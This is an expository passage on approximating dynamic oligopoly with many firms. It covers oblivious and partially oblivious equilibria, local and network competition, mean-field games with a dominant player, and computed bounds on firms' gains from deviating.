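A firm that remembered every shock would need a strategy for every possible history. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2007), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, instead let firms track a short list of statistics $w_t$. The list always includes the current shock and may include a few past shocks or a weighted average of them. In the capacity example, a single weighted average is enough, and can be more useful than a long list of recent shocks, because $K_t$ is a sum of past shocks with weights that fall by a fifth each period.

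In an *extended oblivious equilibrium*, each firm expects to face the average industry for the current value of these statistics, $\tilde s(w)=\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid w_t=w]$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau}\beta^t\big(\pi(x_t,\tilde s(w_t),z_t)-d\,a_t\big)+\beta^\tau\phi_\tau\,\Big|\,x_0=x,\;w_0=w\Big].$$

The entry rate also depends on $w$, and entrants expect to break even whenever there is entry.

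Weintraub and colleagues compute an example in which a common shock raises or lowers the size of the market by 20 percent. When firms track only the current shock, new firms enter only in booms. When firms track the last three shocks, most entry occurs just after conditions improve, either from normal to good or from bad to normal. The long-run average number of firms is nearly the same in both cases, 113.5 in the first and 112.7 in the second. A model in which firms track too little history may therefore get the timing of entry wrong even if it gets the average size of the industry right.

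When firms track three shocks, a computed upper bound on the gain from deviating falls to about 5 percent of a new firm's value, similar to the bound for an industry of the same size without common shocks. More persistent shocks lead to larger errors for a given amount of memory. Tracking more history can also create additional equilibria that poorly approximate Markov perfect equilibrium, because strategies can then depend on old shocks that don't affect profits directly once firms know the current state of the industry.

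### Competition among neighbours

So far, each firm has competed with the whole industry. But a petrol station competes mainly with the stations nearby, and opening more stations in other towns doesn't change that. The Salop circle is a standard model of such a market. Customers are spread evenly around a circle, firms stand at equal distances $h$, and each customer buys one unit from the firm with the lowest sum of price and travel cost, which is $t$ per unit of distance. If a firm charges $p$ and its two neighbours charge $\bar p_{\text{nbr}}$ on average, it sells

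$$h+\frac{\bar p_{\text{nbr}}-p}{t}.$$

If every firm has unit cost $c$, the equilibrium markup is $p-c=th$. On a circle of length 1, $h=1/N$, so the markup goes to zero as firms are added. But if the circle lengthens in proportion to $N$, $h$ and the markup stay the same. With $h=1$ and $t=\$4$, the markup is \$4 whether there are ten firms or ten thousand. Each firm always faces two rivals, so a continuum model with price-taking firms would be wrong for every $N$.

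A better continuum model gives each firm some control over its price but replaces its neighbours' prices with the market average. When all firms have the same cost, this model is exactly right. Now let costs differ at random around a mean $\bar c$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that neighbouring firms know one another's costs and that every firm still makes sales. The continuum model predicts a price of

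$$p_i=t+\frac{\bar c+c_i}{2}\qquad(h=1),$$

whereas the actual equilibrium is

$$p_i=t+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_{k}r^{|k|}c_{i+k},\qquad r=2-\sqrt3\approx0.27,$$

where $k$ counts firms around a long circle. The average price in the continuum model is correct, but its prediction for a single firm has a typical error of $0.24\sigma$ however many firms there are. If costs vary by \$1, the typical error is 24 cents. An analyst could therefore use this model to forecast the market's average price, but not to predict how much one station would raise its price after a neighbour's costs go up.

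The deviation gain doesn't vanish either, though here it is small. If all firms follow the continuum rule, a firm that observes its neighbours' prices can gain $\sigma^2/(32t)$ on average. With $\sigma=\$1$ and $t=\$4$, the gain is less than a cent, or 0.2 percent of the firm's profit.

When firms compete locally and one commits to a price \$1 higher, its immediate neighbours raise theirs by 27 cents and the next two firms by 7 cents. In the model where every firm responds to the market average, each rival's response would be of order $1/N$. A dynamic model of local competition therefore must track each firm's neighbours even when the market is very large.

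### How dense a network must be

The circle is an example of a sparse network, in which the number of direct rivals per firm stays fixed as the market grows. Suppose instead that each firm competes with $d$ others and responds to their average price. If costs are independent and all firms use the continuum rule, the gain from observing those rivals is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{16\,d\,t},$$

which goes to zero as $d$ grows. The number of direct rivals thus takes the place of $N$ in the earlier formulas. A firm with 20 rivals in a market of 10,000 faces about as much sampling noise as it would in a market of 21 firms.

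Daniel Lacker and Agathe Soret reached a similar conclusion for a dynamic game with quadratic costs, in which each player wants to stay close to the average of its neighbours in a network. In networks where every position is alike, they found that the mean-field game is the correct limit only if the number of neighbours grows without bound, though it may grow much more slowly than the number of players. In sparse networks the game can still have a well-defined limit, but not the mean-field one. Distant players have little influence on one another, just as the cost of a firm on the circle hardly affects prices a few firms away.

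Some firms can have few rivals even when the average number is large. Suppose any two of 1,000 firms compete with the same small probability, so that each has 20 rivals on average. About five firms will then have fewer than ten. If the average is five, about seven firms will have none. The continuum is accurate for a typical firm if the average number of rivals becomes large, but it is accurate for all $N$ firms in such a network only if the average grows faster than $\ln N$.

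Even in a dense network, a single average may be the wrong summary if some firms face more competition than others. *Graphon games* handle this by giving each firm a type $u$ between 0 and 1 and letting $W(u,v)$ be the strength of competition between types $u$ and $v$. The function $W$ is the graphon. A firm of type $u$ then responds to its own weighted total,

$$z(u)=\int_0^1W(u,v)\,q(v)\,dv,$$

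where $q(v)$ is the output of type $v$.

For example, take the differentiated products of Cournot Example B with $e=1$ and replace average output with $z(u)$. Half the firms are in a city, where $W=1$ between any two of them, and half are in the countryside, where $W=0.2$. The two groups don't compete with each other. City firms then produce 0.4 and country firms 0.476. A model that gave every firm the average strength of competition, 0.3, would predict 0.435 for both. This is close to the true average of 0.438, but about 9 percent too high for the city and 9 percent too low for the countryside. Adding firms would not reduce these errors, but modelling the two groups separately would remove them.

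A graphon doesn't solve the problem of sparse networks. On a circle of $N$ firms, only about $2/N$ of all possible pairs are neighbours, so the graphon tends to zero as $N$ grows. A zero graphon would describe a market without competition, although each firm still competes with two neighbours.

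## Modelling a few dominant firms alongside many small ones

A continuum alone is a poor model of a market in which one firm competes with everybody and is as large as all its rivals together. Aumann suggested modelling the small traders in such a market as a continuum and the large ones individually. An economist still has to decide when the dominant firm moves and how the small firms respond, and these choices can change the predicted price more than the number of small firms does.

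### One market, three prices

Let a dominant firm compete with $N$ fringe firms that sell the same good, and let demand grow with $N$. If fringe firm $i$ makes $x_i$ and the dominant firm makes $X_0$ for every fringe firm in the market, the price is

$$p = 1 - X_0 - \bar x,\qquad \bar x=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i .$$

The dominant firm produces at no cost, and a fringe firm pays $x^2/2$ to make $x$. With a continuum of fringe firms, each takes the price $p$ as given and produces until its marginal cost $x$ equals $p$. So $\bar x=p$, and the price for a given $X_0$ is $(1-X_0)/2$.

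If all firms choose at the same time, the dominant firm takes $\bar x$ as given and maximises $X_0(1-X_0-\bar x)$. The best $X_0$ is $(1-\bar x)/2$, which equals the resulting price. The fringe's total output also equals the price, so $p=1-2p$. The price is therefore 1/3, and the dominant firm and the whole fringe each sell 1/3.

If the dominant firm instead commits to its output before the fringe chooses, each extra unit of $X_0$ makes the fringe cut back by half a unit, so the price falls by only half as much. The dominant firm maximises $X_0(1-X_0)/2$ by producing 1/2, which gives a price of 1/4 and raises its profit from 1/9 to 1/8.

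A modeller who treats the dominant firm as negligible assumes that it, too, takes the price as given. A firm with no costs would then expand at any positive price, so the predicted price is zero. (Leaving the firm out of the model altogether gives a price of 1/2, which is no better.)

With finitely many fringe firms, each one also allows for its own influence. Its condition becomes $p-x_i/N-x_i=0$, so it makes $Np/(N+1)$, and the prices are

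$$p_{\text{same time}}=\frac{N+1}{3N+2}\approx\frac13+\frac1{9N},\qquad p_{\text{commits first}}=\frac{N+1}{4N+2}\approx\frac14+\frac1{8N}.$$

| Dominant firm | 10 fringe firms | 100 fringe firms | Continuum fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time | 0.344 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| Commits first | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| Takes the price as given | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing ten fringe firms with a continuum changes the price by 3 to 5 percent, and this error shrinks as $1/N$, but the error from choosing the wrong row does not shrink as $N$ grows. A dominant firm that took the price as given could halve its output, raise the price from zero to 1/2 and earn 1/4, whatever the value of $N$. By contrast, a fringe firm that follows the continuum strategy in the first row could gain only $1/(N(N+2))$ of its profit by deviating, or 0.8 percent with ten fringe firms.

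The price is 1/4 only if the dominant firm is truly committed to making 1/2. Once the fringe has chosen 1/4, the dominant firm could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by making 3/8 instead. If the fringe expects this, the price goes back to 1/3. An analyst who uses the second row should therefore be able to identify what binds the dominant firm, such as a plant it has already built or long-term contracts.

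### Mean-field games with a major player

Minyi Huang, one of the engineers who developed mean-field games, added a major player in 2010 to a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Carmona and Zhu (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, give the example of a banking system with a few banks that are too big to fail and many small ones. In their general model, the states of the major player and of minor player $i$ follow

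$$dx^0=b_0(x^0,\mu^N,a^0)\,dt+\sigma_0\,dW^0,\qquad dx^i=b(x^i,\mu^N,x^0,a^i)\,dt+\sigma\,dW^i,$$

where $a^0$ and $a^i$ are their choices, $\mu^N$ is the distribution of the minor players, and the $W$ terms are independent shocks. (The sizes of the shocks, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$, can also depend on states and choices.) The minor players' shocks average out as usual. The major player's shock does not, because $x^0$ affects every minor player, so the distribution stays random even in the limit.

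The static market shows this too. Let the dominant firm's unit cost $c$ be 0 or 0.3 with equal probability, and let all firms observe it before they simultaneously choose output. The price and the average fringe output are both $(1+c)/3$, which is 0.33 or 0.43. A fringe firm that always produced the average of these two outputs would lose about 1.7 percent of its profit, for any large number of firms. As with common shocks, the remedy is to condition the distribution $m$ on the shock's history.

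Unlike an ordinary common shock, the major player makes choices, and its choices change the distribution. For example, if a supermarket chain opens more stores and takes customers from small shops, the shops shrink even if they all stick to their investment plans. Carmona and Zhu start from a guess for $m$ and solve a game between the major player and one representative minor player. The minor player takes $m$ as given, while the major player accounts for how its choices change the conditional distribution. In equilibrium, the guess matches the resulting distribution. They prove that the solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game for both the major and minor players. They also use an example with quadratic costs to show that earlier formulations can give different equilibria.

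In some models the major player can't change the distribution $m$ by deviating, so it can take $m$ as given, as in the market where all firms choose at the same time. This is true in *Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Agents and Conditional Distribution Dependent FBSDEs* (Huang and Tang, 2022), because the major player's state enters the minor players' costs but not their movements, and their strategies are open-loop.

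Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, use feedback strategies instead. Every player observes the major player's state and the distribution, and each minor player also observes its own state. In a Nash equilibrium, the major player takes the minor players' rule as given, but not their actions. Suppose the dominant firm's output comes from a plant that it built last year and runs at full capacity. The fringe's best rule is $\bar x=(1-X_0)/2$, and a dominant firm that takes this rule as given builds a plant of size 1/2. The price is 1/4, the same as if the dominant firm had moved first. A feedback Nash equilibrium can therefore give the dominant firm a first-mover advantage when its past decisions are visible and hard to reverse.

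A Stackelberg leader has a further advantage because it announces its policy for the whole game before the followers choose their rules. It can gain from promising actions that it won't want to carry out when the time comes, such as flooding the market next year if the fringe expands now. Carmona and Wang point out that a well-known major-player model by Bensoussan, Chau and Yam appears to be of this type, since only the minor players are in a Nash equilibrium. An analyst who borrows a model from this literature needs to check which equilibrium it computes. The Stackelberg version suits a regulator with legal authority better than a firm that can revise its plans each year.

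Dominant firms can compete less aggressively when they move first. Carmona and Dayanıklı (2022), in *Mean Field Game Model for an Advertising Competition in a Duopoly*, study two major firms that advertise to a continuum of consumers. Each firm values winning customers from its rival and advertising more than its rival does, and its cost rises with the square of its advertising. If the firms start with equal shares and the cost parameter $c$ and the paper's constant $\epsilon$ are both 1, each firm's advertising level is 1 when everyone chooses at once. The level falls to 0.66 when the firms anticipate how consumers will respond, because each firm then takes into account that its advertising leaves the rival with fewer customers to win. The market splits evenly in both cases, but the firms spend 56 percent less when they anticipate the response. In this model, a firm that starts with the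 smaller share can finish ahead only if the firms anticipate consumers' responses.

A model can also give a major player an advantage while still using Nash equilibrium. Bertucci, Lasry and Lions (2020), in *Strategic Advantages in Mean Field Games with a Major Player*, make the minor players increasingly short-sighted, as small oil producers might be relative to a cartel. In the limit, the minor players respond only to current conditions, which makes the major player's problem much simpler. Other versions let the major player restrict what the minor players can do, or end the game, as a regulator does when it closes a market. Ending the game is an all-or-nothing decision, so an equilibrium may require the major player to randomise. The paper's existence theorems cover only short horizons.

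### Convergence rates and unique equilibria

Carmona and Zhu's approach gives a deviation gain of order $N^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables that describe a minor player. Huang and Tang improve this to $N^{-1/2}$ for their model. For Stackelberg games, most earlier results outside special cases proved convergence without a rate. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games to their Mean Field Limits* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves rates for a broad class in which each follower learns about the leader's actions after a random delay that only that follower knows. Retailers that hear of a manufacturer's new terms at different times would be an example.

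The table gives the rates when fewer than four variables describe each follower. These rates apply to both a follower's gain from deviating and the leader's loss from using the continuum strategy. In the general case, the rate depends on $q$, the highest power of the initial states that has a finite average, and $q$ must exceed 4.

| Assumption | Order of the error | Increase in $N$ that halves it |
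|---|---|---|
| General case | $N^{-(q-2)/(6q-8)}$ | 128 times if $q=6$ |
| Leader's choices don't affect the size of its shocks | $N^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Delays take only certain separate values | $N^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Distribution enters linearly and separately from other variables | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

The slow rates partly reflect the difficulty of comparing a whole distribution of delayed followers with its limit, so convergence may be much faster in a particular market. In the static example, a fringe firm's gain from deviating falls as $1/N^2$. The last row covers markets where rivals matter only through an average such as total output.

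These rates don't rule out several equilibria in the limit game. Lasry and Lions described the game with a major player in 2018 by a pair of master equations. Let $q$ now be the major player's state, $\varphi(t,q,m)$ its expected cost and $U(t,x,q,m)$ a minor player's. The equation for $U$ is the ordinary master equation with two more terms,

$$D_pH^0(q,D_q\varphi,m)\cdot D_qU-\sigma^0\Delta_qU ,$$

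where $H^0$ summarises the major player's best choice and $\sigma^0$ measures the strength of its shocks. These terms account for the major player's chosen and random movements. The equation for $\varphi$ in turn depends on $U$, since the minor players' choices move $m$. This two-way link is why the usual methods fail, and the early existence and uniqueness results held only over short horizons.

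In *Lipschitz Solutions to Mean Field Games with a Major Player and Applications*, Meynard (2026) proves that a unique equilibrium exists over a horizon of any length if the major player's shocks are strong enough and a joint monotonicity condition holds. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the required shock strength doesn't grow with the horizon. An earlier result of this kind required the major and minor players to affect each other less and less over time. Meynard's theorem also covers games in which players respond to one another's current choices, as Cournot firms do. The paper also provides an algorithm whose error shrinks geometrically.

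The condition is a joint version of displacement monotonicity, and we can check a one-period analogue in the dominant-firm market. Take two possible patterns of output, multiply each firm's change in output by the resulting fall in its marginal profit, and add the dominant firm's product to the fringe average:

$$\mathbb E(\Delta x)^2+(\Delta X_0+\Delta\bar x)^2+(\Delta X_0)^2 .$$

This is positive whenever the patterns differ, so the market satisfies the condition. The requirement of strong shocks may be harder to meet. The theorem may not cover a dominant firm whose position hardly changes from year to year, although the equilibrium could still be unique.

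### Partially oblivious equilibrium

Industrial economists have approached the same problem starting from the finite game. In an oblivious equilibrium, each firm tracks only its own state and the industry's long-run average state. *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015) extends this so that every firm also tracks the states of a few dominant firms. With no dominant firms, this partially oblivious equilibrium is an ordinary oblivious equilibrium, and if every firm is dominant it is a Markov perfect equilibrium, provided that both kinds of firm enter and exit in the same way.

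The definition is the same as for extended oblivious equilibrium, except that the dominant firms' states replace the common shocks. A firm at quality level $x_t$ expects a profit of $\pi(x_t,\tilde s(w_t),y_t)$, where $y_t$ lists the dominant firms' current states, $w_t$ combines $y_t$ with any past states that firms track, and $\tilde s(w_t)$ is the long-run average state of the fringe for that value of $w_t$. Dominant and fringe firms at the same quality level may now use different strategies, and all entrants join the fringe.

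Past states matter, as past shocks did, because the fringe adjusts slowly. Many small firms will have stopped investing if a dominant firm has been at the top for ten years, but they won't have had time to react if it got there last month. Benkard and colleagues used only current states in their computations and found that longer histories made little difference in the three models they tried.

Benkard and colleagues also keep the list of dominant firms fixed. If a fringe firm could join it, its chance of doing so would depend on how close the best fringe firms were to the top, which nobody tracks. The dominant firms' current states would no longer be enough to predict their future. They therefore recommend the model for horizons of at most a few decades. In data they cite from John Sutton, the two leading firms changed places in only 18 of 45 industries over 23 years.

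### Experiments with eight firms

To measure the error directly, Benkard and colleagues computed all three kinds of equilibrium in industries small enough to solve exactly. Each industry had eight firms, eight possible levels for each firm, and no entry or exit. Even at this size, a strategy in the exact equilibrium must cover 27,456 combinations of a firm's own level and its rivals' levels. With three dominant firms, the strategies for dominant and small firms together cover 1,248 combinations, while an oblivious strategy covers only the firm's own eight levels. The exact equilibrium took more than ten minutes to compute, the one with three dominant firms about ten seconds, and the oblivious one less than a second.

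In the logit model, where firms invest in quality and set prices, the largest firm's share ranged from about 10 to 30 percent, depending on the cost of investment. Consumer and producer surplus in the oblivious equilibrium were typically within 1 to 2 percent of their exact values. A fringe firm could gain at most 1.5 percent by switching to a strategy that tracked every rival. Adding dominant firms almost always reduced these already small errors.

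The second model was meant as a worst case. Firms choose quantities, and investment lowers their marginal cost by 39 percent per level, so one efficient firm can take nearly the whole market. Small firms would then stop producing, so the model also gives every firm an equal share of a separate local market. The two largest firms usually held over 90 percent of sales, a concentration that Benkard and colleagues find in only about 1 percent of US manufacturing industries. Consumer and producer surplus in the oblivious equilibrium were off by almost 40 percent in the worst cases. With three dominant firms, investment and both kinds of surplus were within 5 percent when products lost a level with probability 0.2 or 0.5 per period.

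When that probability was 0.8, even three dominant firms were not enough. A firm at the bottom then had a 35 to 50 percent chance of reaching the top half of the quality scale within 100 periods, so the firms that most needed tracking were often not those designated as dominant. Benkard and colleagues consider such turnover unrealistic, and Sutton's data support them for most industries, but an analyst can't assume the same of a young industry.

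A market with eight firms is a severe test in one respect, because five fringe firms hardly average out. But the experiments compare only one equilibrium of each kind for each set of parameters, and the models may have other equilibria.

### The concrete industry

Benkard and colleagues also applied the method to Allan Collard-Wexler's published model of the ready-mix concrete industry. Each local market has room for ten firms, which can be small, medium or large. Firms pay to enter or change size, and demand fluctuates. The table shows the percentage error in some long-run averages, calculated from the paper's results, as the number of dominant firms increases.

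| | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active firms | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −5.6 | −4.7 |
| Large firms | −5.6 | −6.5 | −7.3 | −7.3 | −6.5 |
| Entry costs paid | −4.5 | −2.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Costs of changing size | −6.2 | −7.0 | −7.3 | −5.6 | −5.5 |

The oblivious equilibrium is within about 6 percent of the exact one. Benkard and colleagues conclude that a nearly exact match requires four dominant firms, but four give a close match mainly for entry costs. The number of active firms is still almost 5 percent too low, and the error for large firms is slightly bigger than with no dominant firms.

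Much of the error seems to come from fluctuations in a small market, and tracking one or two leaders does little to account for them. In a *simulated* version of the oblivious equilibrium, firms respond to their average profit over all the states the industry might be in, instead of their profit in the average state. This changes the predicted number of firms from 6 percent too low to 6 percent too high. Averaging over the number of competitors matters a great deal in this model because the first competitor reduces a firm's revenue much more than later ones do.

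The faster method allows a more detailed model, which may be more useful than an exact equilibrium. In a model with one dominant firm, Benkard and colleagues increased the number of possible firm sizes from 3 to 15, which raised the number of industry states from about 350,000 to 66 billion. They adjusted revenues to keep the number of firms the same. Medium firms, previously as common as small ones, became twice as common, and the costs of changing size rose by 36 percent. These changes are much larger than the errors in the table. Without the confidential data behind the original model, Benkard and colleagues couldn't tell which version describes the industry better, but an exact solution of a coarse model isn't a safe benchmark by itself.

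### Firms that are dominant because of their label

Making some firms visible changes how those firms behave. In a version of the Cournot model with entry and exit, dominant and fringe firms have identical profits and costs, but the dominant firms invest more at every level, so they are almost always large while the fringe firms are almost always small.

The same mechanism lowered the price from 1/3 to 1/4 in the static market. When a dominant firm invests, its rivals see the investment and cut back, and fewer new firms enter. The same investment by a fringe firm would deter no one, because no one would notice it. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, by contrast, all firms observe one another, and two firms at the same level facing the same rivals behave alike.

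Benkard and colleagues think the asymmetry may be realistic in some markets. If Microsoft enters with a new product, competitors probably watch it more closely than they would an unknown firm with the same product. But the model can't explain why a firm became dominant, because the analyst chose the dominant firms in advance. Analysts also shouldn't use it to predict how long a leader will last, even if its forecasts of total investment and surplus are accurate. A simple check is to compare the investment of a dominant and a fringe firm at the same level. If they differ a lot, the results depend heavily on which firms the analyst labelled dominant, and the analyst should have evidence that rivals watch one firm more closely than the other.

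### Tracking the fringe through a few moments

In *A Framework for Dynamic Oligopoly in Concentrated Industries*, Ifrach and Weintraub (2017) use a moment-based Markov equilibrium, in which each firm observes its own state, the states of the dominant firms and a few moments of the fringe's distribution, such as average firm size. Firms can therefore respond when the fringe is unusually strong, which they can't do in a partially oblivious equilibrium. According to Benkard and colleagues, the model also lets fringe firms become dominant and dominant firms fall back into the fringe, so which firms are dominant is determined within the model.

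A few moments are usually not enough to predict their own future values. For example, two fringes of 100 firms can both have a total capacity of 200, with every firm in the first having a capacity of 2, while half the firms in the second have a capacity of 4 and half have none. If each firm with some capacity adds one unit with probability 0.1, expected total capacity next period is 210 in the first fringe and 205 in the second. A firm that observes only the current total can't tell which fringe it faces. Earlier totals might help it guess, so the total is not Markov, meaning that its past values can help predict its future even when its present value is known.

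If each firm's capacity instead grew by 5 percent on average, each fringe's expected capacity would be 210. The current total would then be enough to predict the average future total, though not necessarily the size of the fluctuations around it. If profits also depend only on the total, a firm loses little by ignoring how it is divided among firms. The method is therefore more reliable when firms grow in proportion to their size than when there are fixed costs or size thresholds.

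When the moments aren't sufficient, the modeller can simulate the industry, record how often the moments move from each value to each other value, and let firms optimise as if these frequencies were the true probabilities. The new strategies change the frequencies, so the modeller repeats both steps until the strategies and frequencies are consistent. An earlier version of *A Framework for Dynamic Oligopoly in Concentrated Industries* warns that the resulting strategies may not be optimal, because the moments can leave out information that affects profits. A firm with better information could then gain by deviating, and this gain need not disappear as the fringe grows. In the capacity example, the expected growth rates remain 5 and 2.5 percent even with a million firms in each fringe.

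### How many dominant firms to track

Benkard and colleagues recommend starting with no dominant firms and adding them only if the oblivious equilibrium isn't good enough. The natural candidates are the firms with the largest market shares. Each addition multiplies the number of states a strategy has to cover. In the concrete model, computing time rose from a few seconds with no dominant firms to a few minutes with one or two and a few hours with three or four.

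The static market gives a rough idea of how large a firm must be to matter. Let fringe firm $i$ own a share $v_i$ of the fringe's plants, each with the same rising costs as before. It then makes $p/(1+v_i)$ per plant instead of $p$. If all firms choose at the same time, the price is

$$p=\frac{1}{3-\sum_i v_i^2/(1+v_i)} .$$

If the other firms are tiny, a fringe firm with 10 percent of the plants raises the price 0.3 percent above the continuum value of 1/3, and one with 30 percent raises it 2.4 percent. The effect is roughly proportional to the square of the firm's share, so an analyst can usually leave a firm in the fringe even if it is several times larger than the other fringe firms.

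Forecasts need a stricter standard because a firm's shocks move the market in proportion to its share, not the square of its share. If the output of the firm with 30 percent of the plants varies by a fifth from year to year, that alone moves fringe output by about 6 percent. Firms that ignore this may still choose nearly the right investment on average, but they will forecast particular years poorly.

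One practical check is to solve the model with one more dominant firm than seems necessary and see whether the results of interest change. A single statistic is not enough to judge by. In the concrete example, entry costs had almost settled with two dominant firms, while the number of active firms had not moved at all. If adding dominant firms doesn't help, the cause may be fluctuations in the rest of the fringe, and tracking a moment of the fringe's distribution is more promising than adding still more firms. Tracking a moment is also more promising if fringe firms often overtake dominant ones in the solved model, because any fixed list of dominant firms will soon be out of date.

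## Measuring the error by computation: bounds and simulations

An analyst can compute the exact equilibrium of a market with eight firms and compare an approximation with it, but this is usually impossible with 200 firms. A convergence theorem gives a rate without a usable constant. To measure the error in such markets, Weintraub and colleagues start from a solved oblivious equilibrium, with the market's own parameters and number of customers, and compute an upper bound on what any firm could gain by deviating from it.

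### A ceiling on the deviation gain

The first step is to solve the one-firm problem. The algorithm starts from a trial entry rate and finds the best strategy for a firm that always faces the average industry. It then updates the average industry to match that strategy, and repeats until the strategy stops changing. If a new firm would earn more than its entry cost, the algorithm raises the entry rate; otherwise, it lowers the rate. Each round involves only one firm's own quality level, and the experiments used at most a hundred levels. The calculation always finished within 30 seconds on a computer from 2009, although no theorem guarantees that it finishes.

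The second step is to draw random industries. The number of firms at each quality level $x$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\tilde s(x)$. These numbers are independent across levels, so the computer can draw a typical industry directly, without simulating its history. If the average industry has 20 firms at level 1 and 5 at level 2, one draw might have 24 and 4.

The third step is to compare profits. For each draw $s$, the computer works out what a firm at every level $y$ would earn, subtracts what it would earn in the average industry, and keeps the largest gap. The gain from deviating, averaged over the states that the industry visits, is then at most

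$$\frac{2}{1-\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_y\big|\pi(y,s)-\pi(y,\tilde s)\big|\Big].$$

With a discount factor of $\beta=0.95$, the multiplier is 40, and a firm that earns a steady profit forever is worth 20 periods of profit. If the average gap is 1 percent of profit, the ceiling is therefore 40 percent of one period's profit, or 2 percent of the firm's value. If the gap behaves like the absolute value of a normal variable, about 310 draws are enough to estimate its average to within 10 percent, with 98 percent confidence.

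### Why the method works without the exact equilibrium

The bound follows from the argument used earlier for mean-field strategies. Let $b$ be the best strategy for a firm that watches every rival. The gain from switching to $b$ is at most the error from valuing $b$ against the average industry instead of the actual one, plus the corresponding error for the oblivious strategy. Each error is the difference between two values of the same strategy, so investment costs and the proceeds from selling the firm cancel, and only the profits differ. In any period the profits differ by at most the largest gap over all quality levels, whatever the firm does under $b$. Adding up the discounted gaps gives a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ for each error.

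The argument doesn't require finding $b$, which could mean solving a problem with as many variables as the exact equilibrium has. It does rely on rivals ignoring the deviation, so that the random industries have the same distribution whatever the firm does. It would fail if rivals cut their investment when the firm grew, or started a price war.

The formula also applies to most other kinds of entry, if the analyst can sample from the resulting industry. It measures the error from ignoring fluctuations and rivals' reactions, but not any further error from replacing the profit function $\pi$ with its limit in an infinite market. An analyst who uses a full continuum model has to check for that error separately, by comparing the two profit functions at the average industry.

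### Tighter bounds

The simple ceiling assumes that a firm is always at the level where the forecast is worst. A firm at level 10 that can move one level per period can't be at level 30 next year. Let $R_k(x)$ be the levels that a firm now at $x$ can reach in $k$ periods, and let $v_x(y)$ be the discounted time that it expects to spend at level $y$ if it keeps to the oblivious strategy. A tighter bound is

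$$\sum_{k\ge0}\beta^k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y\in R_k(x)}\big(\pi(y,s)-\pi(y,\tilde s)\big)\Big]^+ +\;\sum_y v_x(y)\big(\pi(y,\tilde s)-\mathbb{E}\,\pi(y,s)\big),$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero in each draw, before averaging.

The second sum is usually small because good and bad draws offset each other, leaving a remainder that shrinks as $1/N$. The first sum counts only the positive part of the gap, so bad draws can't offset good ones. If the gap is normally distributed with mean zero, its positive part averages about 0.4 standard deviations, so the first sum shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

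If products can lose quality even when their makers invest heavily, the bound can be tightened again. The set $R_k(x)$ allows for a firm climbing one level in every period. In the logit experiments below, however, a product loses a level with probability 0.7 in each period, so even unlimited investment raises quality by only 0.3 levels per period on average, or about six levels over 20 periods. Weintraub and colleagues therefore replace the maximum over reachable levels with an average over this fastest possible climb. This replacement is valid if favourable profit gaps are larger for firms with higher quality. They could not prove this condition for the logit model, but it held in every industry they sampled.

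The bound can be tightened further when firms can't enter or leave. The first sum ignores negative gaps because a firm that can leave might stay only when conditions are favourable. A firm that must stay goes through bad periods as well as good ones, so negative gaps can offset positive ones in the bound.

### How many firms the logit industry needs

The experiments use the logit market described earlier, with $\beta=0.95$ and an entry cost of 35. In the weak case, customers care little about quality, and moving from level 10 to level 20 raises a firm's profit by 7 percent. In the strong case, the same move raises it by 40 percent, and investment costs five times as much. The table shows the number of firms needed to reduce the bound to a given percentage of a firm's value.

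| Entry and exit | Weak quality differentiation | Strong quality differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry, Poisson number of entrants | 150 firms for 3%, 250 for 2% | 200 firms for 4%, 700 for 2% |
| Free entry, nearly constant number of entrants | 60 for 3%, 125 for 2%, 500 for 1% | 125 for 3%, 350 for 2% |
| No entry or exit | 5 for under 0.5% | 20 for 2%, 100 for 1% |

Strong differentiation requires more firms because a few firms at the top then have a large effect on everyone's profit. The industry also has more firms far above the average level, so its state varies more.

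The entry process matters just as much. With Poisson entry, the number of active firms in an industry of 250 has a standard deviation of about 16, or 6 percent, and each firm's profit varies with the number of firms. In the second row, an entry rate of 2.5 means that two or three firms enter, with equal probability. This change alone halves the number of firms needed for a bound of 2 percent. Weintraub and colleagues chose Poisson entry because it simplifies the mathematics, so an analyst should check whether the number of firms fluctuates as much in the data as in the model. If the number in the real industry changes by only 1 or 2 percent a year around its trend, the first row is probably too pessimistic.

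In the third row, the industry fluctuates less because there is no entry or exit, but Weintraub and colleagues also switch to the tighter formula for firms that can't leave. The drop from 250 firms to fewer than five therefore overstates how much entry and exit worsen the approximation itself.

The bounds fall at about the $1/\sqrt N$ rate that the formula suggests. With weak differentiation and nearly constant entry, going from 125 to 500 firms halves the bound, which matches that rate exactly. With strong differentiation and Poisson entry, halving it takes 3.5 times as many firms. An analyst who computes a bound of 4 percent for 100 firms can expect roughly 2 percent for 400.

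### Comparing the bound with the truth

A small deviation gain doesn't guarantee that the model predicts investment or prices well. To test these predictions, Weintraub and colleagues computed the exact Markov perfect equilibrium for ten industries with four firms, 15 quality levels and no entry or exit. Exact methods could then handle at most five to ten firms, and using four made it practical to solve for many sets of parameters. The table shows seven of the ten industries. The bound and the true gain are percentages of a firm's value at the quality level where each is largest, and the other columns give the size of the error in long-run averages.

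| Weight on quality, cost of investment | Bound | True gain | Investment | Producer surplus | Share of largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10 | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 6.6% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.85, 0.70 | 31% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.15, 0.27 | 0.36% | 0.10% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
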